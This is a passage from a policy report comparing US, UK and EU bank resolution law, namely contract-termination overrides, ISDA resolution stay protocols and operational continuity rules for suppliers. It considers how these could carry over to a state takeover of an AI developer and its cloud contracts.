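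The same amendments also apply the rule when a financial regulator appoints a temporary manager, which can happen before resolution. The British override therefore does not depend on a formal finding that the bank has failed. That makes section 48Z a closer model than Title II for a takeover in which the state appoints an administrator to a working company.

Britain took section 48Z from the European Union's bank recovery directive while it was a member. Article 68 of the directive contains the override, which forbids terminating, suspending or modifying a contract because of a measure taken under the directive. Article 69 lets the authority pause payments, Article 70 lets it stop creditors from seizing collateral, and Article 71 lets it suspend termination rights. Each pause may last until midnight at the end of the next business day, the same limit as for Britain's stay and a few hours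 longer than in the United States. Article 71a, added in 2019, requires banks to include recognition of these powers in financial contracts governed by foreign law.

### Safeguards for counterparties

Both devices force a counterparty to continue with a customer it might prefer to leave, so the laws give it protections in return. The most basic is payment. Under Title II, a supplier that keeps serving the failed company is paid the contract price as an administrative expense, ahead of ordinary creditors. It must claim for earlier services alongside other creditors, and a large supplier could lose much of that money.

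The American and British rules differ when the bank fails to pay. In Britain the override applies only while the bank performs its main obligations, so the supplier regains its ordinary rights as soon as the bank misses a payment. In the United States the supplier may need the FDIC's consent to terminate during the first 90 days, even for non-payment. However, the statute adds that the consent rule does not permit the FDIC to breach the contract's other enforceable terms. A cloud provider would probably prefer the British rule, since under the American one it could be owed a very large sum after three months.

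The rule against picking among one counterparty's contracts protects the counterparty's right to offset gains against losses. Suppose a dealer owes the bank $30 million on one swap and the bank owes the dealer $50 million on another, so the dealer is owed $20 million overall. If the FDIC could transfer only the swap that is profitable for the bank, the buyer would collect $30 million from the dealer, and the dealer would have to claim its $50 million from the failed bank. If the bank's creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer would recover $20 million and end up paying $10 million net. With offsetting, the dealer would at worst have a $20 million claim and recover $8 million.

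American law therefore requires the FDIC to transfer all of a counterparty's financial contracts, together with those of its affiliates, or none of them, and to send them to a single institution that is not insolvent. The all-or-none rule also applies when the FDIC cancels financial contracts. In Britain, the *Banking Act 2009 (Restriction of Partial Property Transfers) Order 2009* (2009) protects offsetting in partial transfers. Ordinary service contracts have no close equivalent to this safeguard, although a supplier with one profitable and one loss-making contract with the same customer could have a similar complaint.

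Clearing houses are the counterparties whose own failure would spread the most damage, and the law gives them stronger rights than others. If the FDIC fails to meet a clearing house's demands for collateral, the clearing house may close out its positions immediately, despite the stay.

A contract that survives the takeover binds the supplier, but the FDIC can still cancel it, even after accepting the service for weeks. A court generally cannot stop the FDIC from acting, so the supplier's remedy is money, and its claim cannot exceed what it would have received in a liquidation.

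### What ordinary insolvency law already does

Overrides also exist outside bank resolution. Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code bars a counterparty from ending most continuing contracts solely because the customer is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. The customer can usually keep a contract if it pays its arrears, and can often assign it to a buyer despite an anti-assignment clause. Exceptions cover loans and some contracts that the law treats as personal, including certain intellectual property licences. Derivatives have a separate exemption, so section 365(e) did not stop Lehman's counterparties from terminating theirs.

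Britain adopted a comparable rule only in 2020, when it added section 233B to the Insolvency Act 1986. The section stops suppliers of goods and services from terminating contracts or raising prices because a customer has entered an insolvency procedure. Suppliers also may not refuse to continue until the customer pays its old bills. A supplier can ask a court to release it if continuing would cause hardship, a safeguard that bank resolution law does not offer in the same form. The section excludes banks, insurers and financial contracts.

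The table compares these rules with the bank regimes. In its last column, "transfer" means a transfer to a sound institution with notice before the deadline.

| Law | Event that starts protection | Ordinary supply contracts | Financial contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Deposit Insurance Act | FDIC takes over an insured bank | Override; FDIC must also consent to any termination for 90 days (45 under a conservator) | Stay to 5 p.m. next business day, permanent after transfer |
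| US Dodd-Frank Act, Title II | FDIC takes over another failing financial company | Override; consent needed for 90 days | Same stay; subsidiaries' contracts can also stay in force |
| UK Banking Act 2009 | Official measure, including a temporary manager | Override while main obligations are performed | Same override, plus stay to midnight next business day |
| EU bank recovery directive | Official measure, including early intervention | Override while main obligations are performed | Same override, plus stay to midnight next business day |
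| US Bankruptcy Code, section 365(e) | Bankruptcy case opens | Override, with exceptions | Counterparty may terminate at once |
| UK Insolvency Act 1986, section 233B | Insolvency procedure begins | Override, with release for hardship | Excluded |

An AI developer is an ordinary company, so only the last two rows could apply to it today, and only once it had entered an insolvency procedure.

### The devices in use

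The British mortgage lender Northern Rock came under state ownership in February 2008 through the temporary *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* (2008), which allowed the transfer of a failed bank's shares or business, as Mondaq's *The Banking Act 2009* explains. The act required the Treasury to set up a compensation scheme for the shareholders. Northern Rock remained the same legal person, so its contracts did not have to be transferred. The government had already guaranteed its deposits, and suppliers had little reason to fear that they would not be paid. The emergency powers lapsed on 21 February 2009, when the main provisions of the Banking Act 2009 took effect, according to CMS's *The Banking Act 2009* (2009).

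Britain has used the new transfer powers twice, according to the Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026). In March 2009 the core of the Dunfermline Building Society went to Nationwide, a larger society, and another part went to a bridge bank that Nationwide acquired in June. A special administration wound up the rest. The law allows such transfers without the consent of customers or counterparties. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold all the shares of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC over a weekend. The arm kept its contracts because only its owner had changed, and section 48Z stopped counterparties from treating the sale as a default.

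The American parent's bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, so the stay on its financial contracts ran until 5 p.m. on Monday 13 March. That Monday the FDIC moved the bank's deposits, most of its assets and its financial contracts to a bridge bank. It told vendors and other counterparties that they were legally obliged to keep performing and that the bridge bank could pay them. First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the business about two weeks later. It is hard to know whether any vendor tried to leave, because neither side would have had much reason to publicize a dispute settled privately.

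Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, argues from the events of the same weekend that officials will not risk an untested tool in a panic. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a resolution plan in 2022, but regulators set it aside, guaranteed all deposits at the failed banks and supported the whole banking sector, without using Title II. Zhang proposes applying Title II to somewhat smaller institutions first, so that agencies gain experience. The criticism does not apply to the basic FDIC takeover, which the agency has carried out many times and did use in 2023. But Title II's rule for subsidiaries' contracts remains untested.

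These cases show that authorities can transfer a bank in days without asking its counterparties. They are weaker evidence that an override can keep a supplier in its contract if it objects to the new controller. In 2023 the government or a large bank backed the failed bank's payments, and its suppliers had no obvious political or commercial objection to the new owner. A cloud provider that competes with the AI developer it hosts, or opposes the government's plans for it, might behave differently.

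### The economic dispute over stays on derivatives

Before 2008, American regulators mostly argued for protecting counterparties' right to end their contracts with a failed firm, because they feared that a counterparty trapped in those contracts might fail too. A 1998 House report on the *Financial Contract Netting Improvement Act of 1998* presents the regulators' proposals on ending and offsetting financial contracts as a defence against systemic risk, the spread of failure from one institution to others.

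Franklin Edwards and Edward Morrison challenged that reasoning in 2005. They pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The Federal Reserve organized its rescue because it feared what would happen if the fund's counterparties all closed their contracts at once, so the right to close them was part of the danger. Edwards and Morrison still thought derivatives should usually escape the automatic stay, but for a different reason. A stay exists to stop creditors from dismantling a viable business by removing assets it cannot replace. Cash and traded securities are replaceable, so removing them does not usually destroy a viable business.

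Mark Roe, a law professor, argued in 2011 that special treatment makes a crisis more likely. Counterparties that know they can leave first and take their collateral have less reason to check whether the firm is sound. The firm can then borrow too much through short-term contracts that disappear when it gets into trouble. Defenders reply that a guaranteed exit can calm counterparties before a failure. One expert at GAO's discussions said this certainty may limit runs on a firm, because counterparties need not rush out early. Counterparties may therefore both monitor a firm less in good times and panic less at the first sign of trouble.

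In a 2015 model by the economists Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke, giving derivatives priority moves the risk of a firm's default to its lenders, although the derivatives market can often bear that risk more cheaply. The lenders charge the firm more as a result, so priority helps only when the ability to offset many contracts makes hedging sufficiently cheaper. GAO had noted in 2013 that lenders know they are less well protected and charge for the risk, so it is hard to tell whether they lose overall. That answers the complaint that priority is unfair to lenders, but not Bolton and Oehmke's argument, because in their model the lenders already charge the right price and the firm still pays the extra cost.

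In 2012 the economist Darrell Duffie and the law professor David Skeel took a more selective position. They accepted that exempting derivatives from stays can weaken monitoring, encourage forced sales of collateral and delay a distressed firm's decision to file for bankruptcy. But they favoured keeping the exemption for loans secured on easily sold securities and for derivatives that pass through a clearing house. They saw a stronger case for stays on contracts that are harder to value or replace.

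In 2013, 11 of 14 experts on a GAO panel thought that subjecting all financial contracts to the full automatic stay would make bankruptcies less orderly and effective. They split seven to seven on a temporary stay. Industry representatives generally opposed the changes, so the results partly reflect who was on the panel. Several experts said that a temporary stay would help only if the contracts could be transferred, for example to a buyer or a bridge company. Others warned that selling a failed firm's derivatives to another large dealer would concentrate risk further.

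The case against staying derivatives is much weaker when applied to servers. A dealer that loses a swap can usually buy another, and each day of delay exposes it to price movements. A cloud provider that still receives its monthly fee faces no comparable daily risk, while its customer may be unable to find equivalent capacity for months. Under Edwards and Morrison's test, a stay should protect assets like a reserved cluster of AI chips. However, their reasoning assumes that creditors are competing for what remains of a troubled business, which they would not be if a state took over a healthy developer.

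## The ISDA protocols: applying a stay to contracts under foreign law

A stay reliably binds only the courts of the country that imposed it. Large banks trade derivatives across borders, often under English or New York law, and a court applying that law may disregard a stay ordered by another country's authority.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) gives the example of a British bank's holding company entering resolution while its American subsidiary has derivatives with an American counterparty under New York law. British law would stop the counterparty from using a cross-default clause to end the trades, but a New York court might not recognize the British stay. The counterparty could then terminate the trades even though the subsidiary had not failed.

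The same doubt exists in the other direction. Geen, Grosshandler and colleagues (2015), in *A Step Closer to Ending Too-Big-To-Fail*, expected American courts to enforce an American stay on contracts under New York law, but were unsure what an English court would do with a contract under English law. They thought the uncertainty was greatest for contracts of subsidiaries that were not themselves in resolution. Lehman's collapse produced more than 80 separate proceedings around the world, and many authorities now plan to put only a group's top company into resolution while its subsidiaries keep trading. Regulators particularly need to preserve the subsidiaries' contracts because that plan fails if counterparties can terminate them.

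Countries could fix this by passing laws that recognize one another's stays, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) prefers this solution in the long run. When Geen and colleagues wrote, most countries had no such law. Where one existed, recognition was usually discretionary, so a bank could not count on it. Regulators therefore turned to contractual recognition, in which the counterparty agrees in the contract that the foreign stay binds it. The New York judge can then apply the stay by enforcing the contract under New York law.

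### How one signature amends many contracts

Most derivatives traders use ISDA's standard master agreement, but each pair of firms signs its own copy, often with changes. Adding a recognition term to these copies one at a time would take years. ISDA instead uses a protocol, a standard amendment that any firm can accept by sending ISDA a letter. The firm cannot alter the letter, and ISDA publishes the names of those who sign. Once two firms have signed, the amendment applies to all covered contracts between them.

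Eighteen banks form 153 possible pairs, so 18 letters can replace up to 153 negotiations. The actual numbers of letters and negotiations are higher because each legal entity in a banking group generally signs for itself.

The protocols amend only contracts that exist when the later of the two firms signs. For a new master agreement, the parties have to add a sentence that brings in the protocol's terms. A firm can give notice of withdrawal only in October, and the notice affects only its contracts with firms that sign after the end of that year. A counterparty therefore cannot sign and then withdraw when a particular bank gets into trouble.

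### The 2014 protocol

In November 2013 regulators from Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States asked ISDA to revise its standard documents. ISDA published the first Resolution Stay Protocol a year later, and 18 of the largest dealers signed it, including JP Morgan Chase, Deutsche Bank, Nomura and Credit Suisse. The protocol took effect on 1 January 2015. ISDA (2014) estimated that these signatures would extend stays to more than 90% of the banks' outstanding derivatives, measured by notional value, the sum on which the payments are calculated. The share was presumably so high because the large dealers trade heavily with one another.

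Section 1 of the protocol covers special bank resolution laws. If a signer's counterparty, or that counterparty's parent or guarantor, enters resolution, the signer has only the termination rights it would have if the contract were governed by the law of the country carrying out the resolution. In ISDA's example, the American counterparty would have to respect the British stay. Section 1 also lets the resolution authority transfer the contract to a buyer despite an anti-assignment clause, to the extent the authority's own law allows.

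Section 1 creates no stay of its own, so the law of the country carrying out the resolution determines how long the stay lasts and when it becomes permanent.

The protocol lists six countries whose laws signers accept from the start: France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other countries' laws qualify only if they meet certain conditions. Among other things, they must limit the stay to two business days, protect the offsetting of gains and losses, and not discriminate against creditors because of their nationality.

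### A stay created by contract

American regulators require the largest banking groups to plan for failure under ordinary bankruptcy law, which does not stop counterparties from using cross-default clauses in derivatives. Because there is no statutory stay for the protocol to recognize, Section 2 creates one.

Section 2 applies when an affiliate of the trading company, usually its parent, enters certain American insolvency proceedings. If the contract only lists that affiliate as one whose default allows termination, the counterparty gives up the right to terminate on that ground. If the affiliate guaranteed the trades, its bankruptcy may deprive the counterparty of protection, so the protocol restricts termination less. When the guarantor files for reorganization under Chapter 11, the counterparty must wait one business day or 48 hours, whichever is longer.

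The stay becomes permanent only if the bankrupt parent does one of two things within that time:

- It transfers its guarantee, along with its whole ownership of the trading company, to a new company or a buyer. The recipient must keep paying its creditors and stay out of insolvency during the stay.
- It keeps the guarantee and obtains a court order that puts claims under the guarantee ahead of those of its other creditors.

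In both cases the trading company must keep the registrations and licences it needs to do business. The counterparty may still terminate if the trading company itself misses a payment or becomes insolvent, unless a resolution law prevents termination.

Lehman's bankruptcy shows the limits of Section 2. The parent filed on a Monday, so the counterparties of its derivatives subsidiary would have had to wait until Wednesday to terminate their contracts. Lehman had prepared no transfer and would have struggled to complete one in two days. Even if it had succeeded, the counterparties could have terminated when the subsidiary filed for its own bankruptcy less than three weeks later. Section 2 helps only a group that has planned for its own failure and can keep its subsidiaries solvent.

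The protocols have not been fully tested either. Credit Suisse was one of the first 18 signatories, but it was sold to UBS in 2023 rather than put into resolution.

### Why voluntary signing stalled

Each of the 18 dealers that signed gave up rights against the other 17 and received the same promise from them, which made its own failure easier to manage. A pension fund or hedge fund has no such reason to sign. It would give up a right and receive nothing comparable, because these resolution laws are not meant for funds and nobody was planning to use them to rescue one.

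Geen and colleagues reported that many fund managers considered signing undesirable, or even contrary to their duties to investors, because the right to terminate contracts with a failing bank has economic value. A manager who signed early would also have been at a disadvantage to competitors who waited. Mondaq's *Derivatives update one step closer to obligatory contractual stays on termination rights* likewise described firms other than the systemically important ones as unlikely to sign until regulators compelled them.

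The managers' objection is much weaker if the large banks refuse to trade without the term. A fund that signs then gets access to the banks it needs, and its investors are better off than if it had refused. Regulators made the banks refuse by placing the duty on them.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, proposed such a rule in May 2015. The proposal would bar a bank from taking on new obligations, or materially changing old ones, under a foreign-law financial contract unless the contract contained the recognition term, according to Mondaq's *Suspension of Contractual Rights of Counterparties to UK Banks* (2015). The final rule, adopted that November, applied from June 2016 to contracts with other banks and from January 2017 to contracts with everyone else.

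American regulators phased in their rules between January 2019 and January 2020, starting with contracts between regulated banks. The rules mainly cover the world's most systemically important banking groups, including the American operations of foreign ones. These groups' swaps, repurchase agreements and other contracts that American law calls "qualified financial contracts" must recognize the FDIC's powers and limit cross-defaults in the way Section 2 does. Contracts with clearing houses are exempt, as are contracts that give the counterparty no relevant exit right and do not restrict transfers. A contract under American law with an American counterparty does not need to recognize the FDIC's powers, because those powers already bind the counterparty.

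The European Union's version, Article 71a of its bank recovery directive, applies once the parties to a foreign-law contract create a new obligation or materially change an old one. Member states had until 28 December 2020 to put it into national law.

None of these rules directly requires a fund to do anything. A fund can keep its full termination rights, but regulated banks cannot offer it new trades on those terms.

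### The later protocols

ISDA replaced the first protocol in November 2015 with the Universal Resolution Stay Protocol, which 21 banks signed at its launch. Its main addition was an annex for securities financing, which means lending securities or borrowing cash against them. ISDA wrote the annex with three other trade associations, because firms do this business under those associations' master agreements. The regulators had asked for the annex because a failing bank could lose its short-term funding as quickly as its swaps. A second, optional annex extends the protocol to other contracts that national rules cover.

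The Universal Protocol was a poor fit for funds, because signers accept the stays of every qualifying country, even if no rule requires it. In May 2016 ISDA therefore launched the Jurisdictional Modular Protocol, which has a separate module for each country, so a fund can accept the British stay without accepting the Japanese one. Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* explains that each module closely follows its country's requirements. Britain's module came first, and ISDA has since added others for countries including Switzerland, Hong Kong and Canada. A single EU module replaced the French, German and Italian ones.

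Most of the national modules let a fund choose which banks it amends its contracts with, but ISDA's *BRRD II Omnibus Jurisdictional Module* (2021), the EU version, does not. A fund that signs for Germany, for example, amends its covered contracts with every bank that has signed as a bank subject to the German rule.

The 2018 US Resolution Stay Protocol also bars a fund from choosing which of the signing banks it applies to, because the American rules accept a protocol as a way to comply only if it applies to all the regulated banks that sign. ISDA based it on the Universal Protocol but made it one-sided. A fund that signs accepts limits on its rights against regulated banks, but its contracts with other funds that sign don't change. The protocol covers the same six countries as the 2014 protocol and cannot expand to others automatically. Signing costs $500 and is open to individuals.

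The table gives the latest available counts, from ISDA's public lists, of parties that have joined the Universal Protocol, the Japanese module, the Singapore module and the US protocol.

| Protocol or module | Written mainly for | Parties | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Universal Protocol | Large dealers | 400 | 6 November 2024 |
| Japanese module | Counterparties of banks under Japanese rules | 2,133 | 1 July 2026 |
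| Singapore module | Counterparties of banks under Singapore's rules | 161 | 26 August 2025 |
| 2018 US Protocol | Counterparties of banks under US rules | 33,013 | 17 November 2026 |

These counts do not equal the number of firms, since one company may sign for dozens of subsidiaries and a fund manager may sign once for hundreds of clients. They also leave out firms that added a recognition clause directly to their contracts. ISDA publishes templates for these clauses.

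The gap between 400 and 33,013 is still too large to be explained by differences in counting. ISDA never expected funds to join the Universal Protocol, so the lower figure does not measure how many funds refused. But the higher figure fits Geen and colleagues' prediction that widespread signing would follow regulation.

### The dispute over opt-outs

Banks that signed the Universal Protocol accepted foreign stays on the condition that the stays remained short. A signer may opt out if it determines in good faith that a change in a country's law materially harms its termination rights, for example by lengthening the stay. Because early signers did not want to remain bound if their competitors never were, a signer could also opt out with respect to a bank whose home country had not made recognition compulsory by a deadline, initially 1 January 2018.

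In November 2016 the European Commission tested the first of these conditions by proposing two new pauses on a troubled bank's payments, each lasting up to five working days, one before resolution and one during it. ISDA's *Proposed Moratoria Under the BRRD* (2017), named after the EU's bank recovery directive, calculated that these pauses and the existing two-day stay could total 12 days, during which a counterparty could neither collect what the bank owed it nor terminate. ISDA concluded that signers could reasonably treat this as grounds to opt out.

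The threat was serious because a signer could opt out against one bank and not another, so the weakest banks would probably lose their protection first. A signer could also wait to opt out until a bank showed signs of distress. The bank would still have to respect a stay if that signer failed. Once a signer opted out, recognition of a stay on its contracts with the bank would again depend on foreign courts, which the FSB had warned might act too slowly even if they were willing to help.

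American banking groups took the same complaint to the US Treasury secretary. In *Proposed amendments to EU law affecting global financial stability* (2017), TCH and SIFMA argued that the threat of a long pause would make counterparties flee European banks earlier, and so make failures more likely. They also warned that banks could have to hold more capital, the financial cushion required against losses. American rules let a bank offset what it owes a counterparty against what it is owed only if foreign stays are "substantially similar" to American ones. If they are not, a bank that is owed $50 million on one swap and owes the same counterparty $30 million on another would have to hold capital against $50 million instead of $20 million.

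These groups represent firms that would have had to wait for their money, so they had good reason to emphasize the dangers. Their strongest point concerns opt-outs, because it follows from the wording of the protocol and not from a forecast of market behavior. Risk.net reported in *Extended resolution swap stays divide European lawmakers* that the Single Resolution Board, the EU's central resolution authority, defended the Commission's plan while the European Parliament and the member states' governments were turning against it.

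The opponents largely won. Article 33a of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/879* (2019) lets an authority suspend payments before resolution, once it has found that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The suspension must end by midnight at the end of the next business day, and an authority that has used it may not add the separate resolution stays. The final text also exempts payments to non-EU clearing houses that the EU recognizes, which addresses part of the American groups' complaint. These limits largely removed the ground for opting out, although the power to suspend payments before resolution was new.

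In *Extending the moratorium tool*, AFME, a trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, opposes a later attempt to lengthen the pause and asks lawmakers to exclude financial contracts from any extension. ISDA included no opt-outs in the Modular Protocol and removed or narrowed several in the US version. Both texts follow binding rules, so a signer has less need to opt out if other firms fail to join.

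### What other industries could copy

The EU has extended bank-style resolution to insurers. ISLA and ICMA's *The Impact of IRRD on SFTs* (2025) describes the insurance directive as modelled on the bank directive. Insurers are also regulated financial firms, so this extension is weak evidence of how well the approach would work for a technology company.

Some features of the protocols could also work outside finance. A single standard text saves negotiation, and each signer knows that others have accepted the same terms. A rule that applies only to the company that might be taken over can reach foreign suppliers outside the regulator's authority. If the stay is short and fixed, the counterparty knows the most it can lose, and the 2017 dispute suggests that acceptance weakens quickly if governments can lengthen the stay later.

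The AI industry lacks much of what made the protocols possible. By 2017 ISDA had more than 875 members in 68 countries, from both sides of the market, and its master agreement was already in wide use. AI developers and their cloud providers have no equivalent trade body and negotiate their large contracts individually. This is less of an obstacle when there are few parties. Five developers and five cloud providers could have at most 25 relationships, few enough to amend one by one.

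The difference in bargaining power is more serious. The banks that might need a stay were also the dominant derivatives dealers, so funds had to accept their terms or lose access to much of the market. An AI developer is usually the customer of a few large cloud providers that have many other customers. If a regulator barred developers from renting servers from any provider that had not accepted a stay, a provider that refused would lose some business, but the developer might lose the computing power it needs to operate. A rule for AI would probably have to bind the cloud providers too, which is much harder when they are foreign.

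The providers would also have less reason to volunteer than the first 18 banks did, because they would be giving up a right without receiving a similar promise in return. There is no takeover law yet for them to recognize, so under an equivalent of Section 1 a provider would be accepting powers that no legislature has defined. Section 2 is the more useful model, because the contract itself sets the length of the stay and the conditions the customer must meet to keep the supplier.

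## Operational continuity rules for service contracts

The ISDA protocols cover only financial contracts. A bank also needs servers, software and payroll, and no protocol amends the contracts for those. Regulators expect each bank to identify the services it cannot do without and to negotiate terms that keep them running through a resolution. Large cloud companies have accepted many of these terms for their banking customers, so they already give banks much of what a state would want after taking over an AI developer.

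The statutory override stops many suppliers from leaving because of a resolution, but it may not bind foreign suppliers, and it does not require suppliers to help customers move elsewhere. Operational continuity rules address both problems, mainly through contract terms.

### From critical functions to the services behind them

The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024), which dates from 2016 and was updated in 2024 with a note on digital services, contains three linked definitions.

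- A critical function is an activity that a bank performs for others and whose failure would disrupt services vital to the economy and to financial stability. The bank's size, market share, complexity or connections to other firms may make it critical.
- A critical shared service is an activity performed for one or more parts of the banking group, whose failure would cause a critical function to collapse or seriously impede it.
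- Operational continuity is the means of keeping critical shared services going, so that the bank can either maintain its critical functions or wind them down in an orderly way.

Making payments for households, for example, is a critical function, and the data centre that stores their account balances provides a critical shared service. The guidance deals mainly with routine services like data storage, which contract terms can secure. The FSB considers the guidance's arrangements unsuitable for services that involve taking risks or making strategic judgements, such as parts of a bank's treasury.

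The EU's Single Resolution Board applies a wider version to the large banks it oversees. Its *Operational Guidance on Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2025) adds "essential services", which support the business lines a bank needs to keep for its restructuring to succeed. The Board treats a service as critical if an interruption would have a material impact on a critical function and the bank could not replace the service within a reasonable time at comparable scope, quality and cost. It sets no standard period for replacement, because some functions can survive longer than others without a given service. A substitute that would be a poor choice in normal times can still count as comparable in a resolution.

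Rented computing capacity would easily pass the same test at most AI developers. The FSB's definition of a critical function fits these developers less well, because it depends on the harm a failure would do to the public. If a government took over a developer to keep a dangerous model out of use, it would need another justification for holding suppliers to their contracts.

### Three ways to obtain a service

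The FSB distinguishes three models for providing services. Large banks usually combine them, and the FSB does not prefer any of them.

In the in-house model, a division of the regulated bank runs the service. The resolution authority already has power over the bank, so it can keep the division working. Problems arise when the authority wants to sell part of the business, because that part may depend on a division that stays behind, on staff whose own business line is closing, or on software that the parent company owns.

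In the group service company model, a separate company in the banking group owns the systems and charges the other companies for using them. The service agreements record which company receives which service, which makes the group easier to split. But the authority may have no power over the service company if it is unregulated or based abroad. The company may also run short of money if the group's banks pay late. The Single Resolution Board therefore expects an unregulated service company to have liquid resources worth at least half its annual fixed overheads, kept apart from the group's other assets.

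The outside supplier model produces the most formal contracts, and a supplier with many customers can usually survive the failure of one. However, the authority has little or no power over the supplier, which may change its terms or leave. Most AI developers get their computing capacity from outside suppliers, while Google is closer to the in-house model.

Preparing for a split can also make a bank less efficient. The FSB notes that separate IT systems for different regions would help with a restructuring but could cost more and add operational risk in normal times.

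### The four features of a resolution-resilient contract

The Single Resolution Board expects every contract for a critical or essential service to have four features:

- **No termination, suspension or change.** The supplier may not end or suspend the service, or alter its terms, because of the resolution or the restructuring that follows.
- **Transferability.** The bank or the resolution authority may transfer the service to a new recipient, such as a buyer or a bridge institution.
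- **Help with transition.** If the service moves to a new recipient or a new supplier, the current supplier must support an orderly move. Where necessary it must continue on the same terms for a reasonable period, even if the contract ends in the meantime. The Board gives 24 months as an example.
- **Continued service to divested units.** If the bank sells one of its companies, the group's own service provider can go on serving that company for a reasonable period, again with 24 months as the example.

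All four apply only while the parties keep performing their substantive obligations, which for the bank mainly means paying. A supplier therefore cannot terminate because of the resolution, but it keeps its right to terminate for non-payment.

The transition period is long because selling or closing parts of a bank can take many months, even if the authority stabilizes it over a weekend. Suppose a bank enters resolution in March and its cloud contract expires in June. A ban on termination would not help in July, because the contract would have expired without the supplier terminating it. With a 24-month transition term running from the expiry date, the supplier would have to keep providing the service at the old price for two more years.

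The transition term also limits the damage from a termination-for-convenience clause. On the plain wording of the Board's guidance, a supplier that used such a clause during a resolution would still have to provide the service for a reasonable period afterwards.

The FSB's list of contract terms overlaps with these features but differs in two ways. It extends continued service to outside suppliers, so if a supplier has contracted to serve a whole group, companies that leave the group in a resolution should be able to keep using the service for a reasonable time. The FSB also says that prices should not change "solely" because of the resolution. A supplier could try to exploit that word by attributing an increase to something else, such as higher energy costs, so a fixed price or pricing formula would give better protection.

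### Contracts under EU law and under foreign law

The Board requires less of contracts governed by the law of an EU member state and subject to its courts, because the bank recovery directive already gives the authority override powers. The bank generally does not have to negotiate new clauses, only to show that the supplier knows about the authority's powers and their effect on the contract, so that the supplier is less likely to challenge them. The Board prefers a reference in the contract itself but accepts a written notice if the bank keeps evidence of it.

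There are exceptions. The Board may ask for explicit clauses or a legal opinion if a member state has put the directive into national law in an unusual way. Banks that plan for a bail-in also need explicit clauses to protect their contracts during the later reorganization, unless the contracts already provide that protection. This is probably because the directive protects contracts mainly against the effects of the authority's own measures, while the bank's managers decide much of the reorganization after a bail-in.

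A contract governed by the law of a non-EU country must contain all four features in its text. The supplier must also accept that the authority may suspend or restrict its rights. This is contractual recognition, which the ISDA protocols also use for derivatives. Service contracts, however, have no standard master agreement, so a bank cannot amend hundreds of them with one letter.

Even if a contract is under EU law, the Board expects the bank to assess how effective that law would be in practice when the supplier is based outside the EU. An AI developer under British or European control would have a similar problem with an American cloud company, whatever law the contract named.

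### When a supplier refuses

The Board accepts that banks cannot always persuade suppliers to amend their contracts. A bank must be able to show that it tried and explain why it failed. It must also inform the supplier of the authority's powers, even though the Board calls their effect on foreign-law contracts "a complex question". The bank may add that those powers apply only while the supplier is paid.

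The bank should then try to reduce the risk in other ways. It can move the service to a supplier that accepts the terms or bring it back into the group. If neither is feasible and the service is important enough, the Board may expect the bank to hold enough liquid resources to pay for at least six months of the service from the start of the crisis measures.

Suppose a software supplier charges a bank €36 million a year and refuses to amend its contract to guarantee service through any resolution. The bank would set aside at least six months of fees, or €18 million. It would have to keep this money legally separate from the group's other assets, for instance in an account with a third party, so that the failure of any group company could not block access to it. The bank would also ask the supplier to commit formally to continuing service for the period covered, on condition that it is paid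 up front. The supplier might agree to this even though it refused the broader guarantee.

This fallback follows from the regulators' view of why suppliers leave. The Board writes that a supplier's "key issue" is likely to be whether it will continue to be paid, whatever the contract or the law provides. The FSB similarly considers the risk of termination low if the supplier can be reasonably confident of payment, and recommends contacting suppliers early to reassure them.

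Neither regulator cites cases to support this view, but it makes sense for a failing bank's ordinary suppliers, who lose revenue by leaving and have no quarrel with the new managers. It is less convincing for a cloud company that competes with the AI developer or opposes the takeover. Pre-funding could still help if such a supplier used the risk of non-payment as a pretext for leaving. But a reserve covering six months of a leading AI developer's computing costs would be far larger than one covering six months of most of a bank's service contracts.

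An employer cannot hold staff in their jobs as it can hold a supplier to a contract. The Board expects banks to identify the roles they could not quickly refill, train successors, and prepare bonuses or other incentives to offer at short notice. It suggests, for example, retention agreements of at least 12 months. It generally advises against clauses that automatically lengthen notice periods in a resolution, because they can restrict the later restructuring and local employment law may forbid them. A state that took over an AI developer would also depend on the developer's engineers being willing to stay.

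### How these rules reached cloud companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made many of these terms compulsory in technology contracts. The regulation has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 30, which Google Cloud reproduces in a guide for its customers, lists what a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract has to:

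- describe the services and the conditions for subcontracting them;
- state where the supplier will provide the services and process data;
- ensure that the firm can recover its data if the supplier fails or the contract ends;
- set service levels, termination rights and minimum notice periods;
- oblige the supplier to cooperate fully with the firm's regulators and resolution authorities, including people they appoint.

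Contracts that support critical or important functions must also give the firm and its regulators audit rights, require the supplier to test its contingency plans, and provide for a "mandatory adequate transition period". During that period the supplier continues the service to reduce disruption or to allow effective resolution and restructuring.

Article 30 does not set the length of the transition period. The ban on suppliers terminating because of a resolution comes from the bank recovery directive and the Board's guidance, not from Article 30. But the duty to cooperate with people appointed by a resolution authority partly solves a problem with industrial takeovers, where a supplier might question whether a government's administrator can give it instructions.

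Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its own expectations in a 2021 supervisory statement, SS4/21, which took effect in January 2023. The statement applies to larger banks and, like the EU guidance, covers services that support core business lines as well as critical functions. As long as a bank keeps paying, it needs contracts that a supplier cannot end or change because of a resolution. This applies to all suppliers, including cloud companies.

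DORA's contract requirements and SS4/21 both place the duty on the financial firm, as the rules on derivatives do. A cloud company can refuse the terms, but it then loses regulated customers. Because every bank it serves makes the same request, it has a strong reason to write a standard addendum, unlike a hedge fund with one or two contracts to amend.

### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer banks

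Microsoft says on its site that its Financial Services Amendment, an add-on to its standard contract, contains business continuity and resolution provisions. The reseller CDW reproduces the full amendment in its *Digital Operational Resilience Act ("DORA") Variation* (2025).

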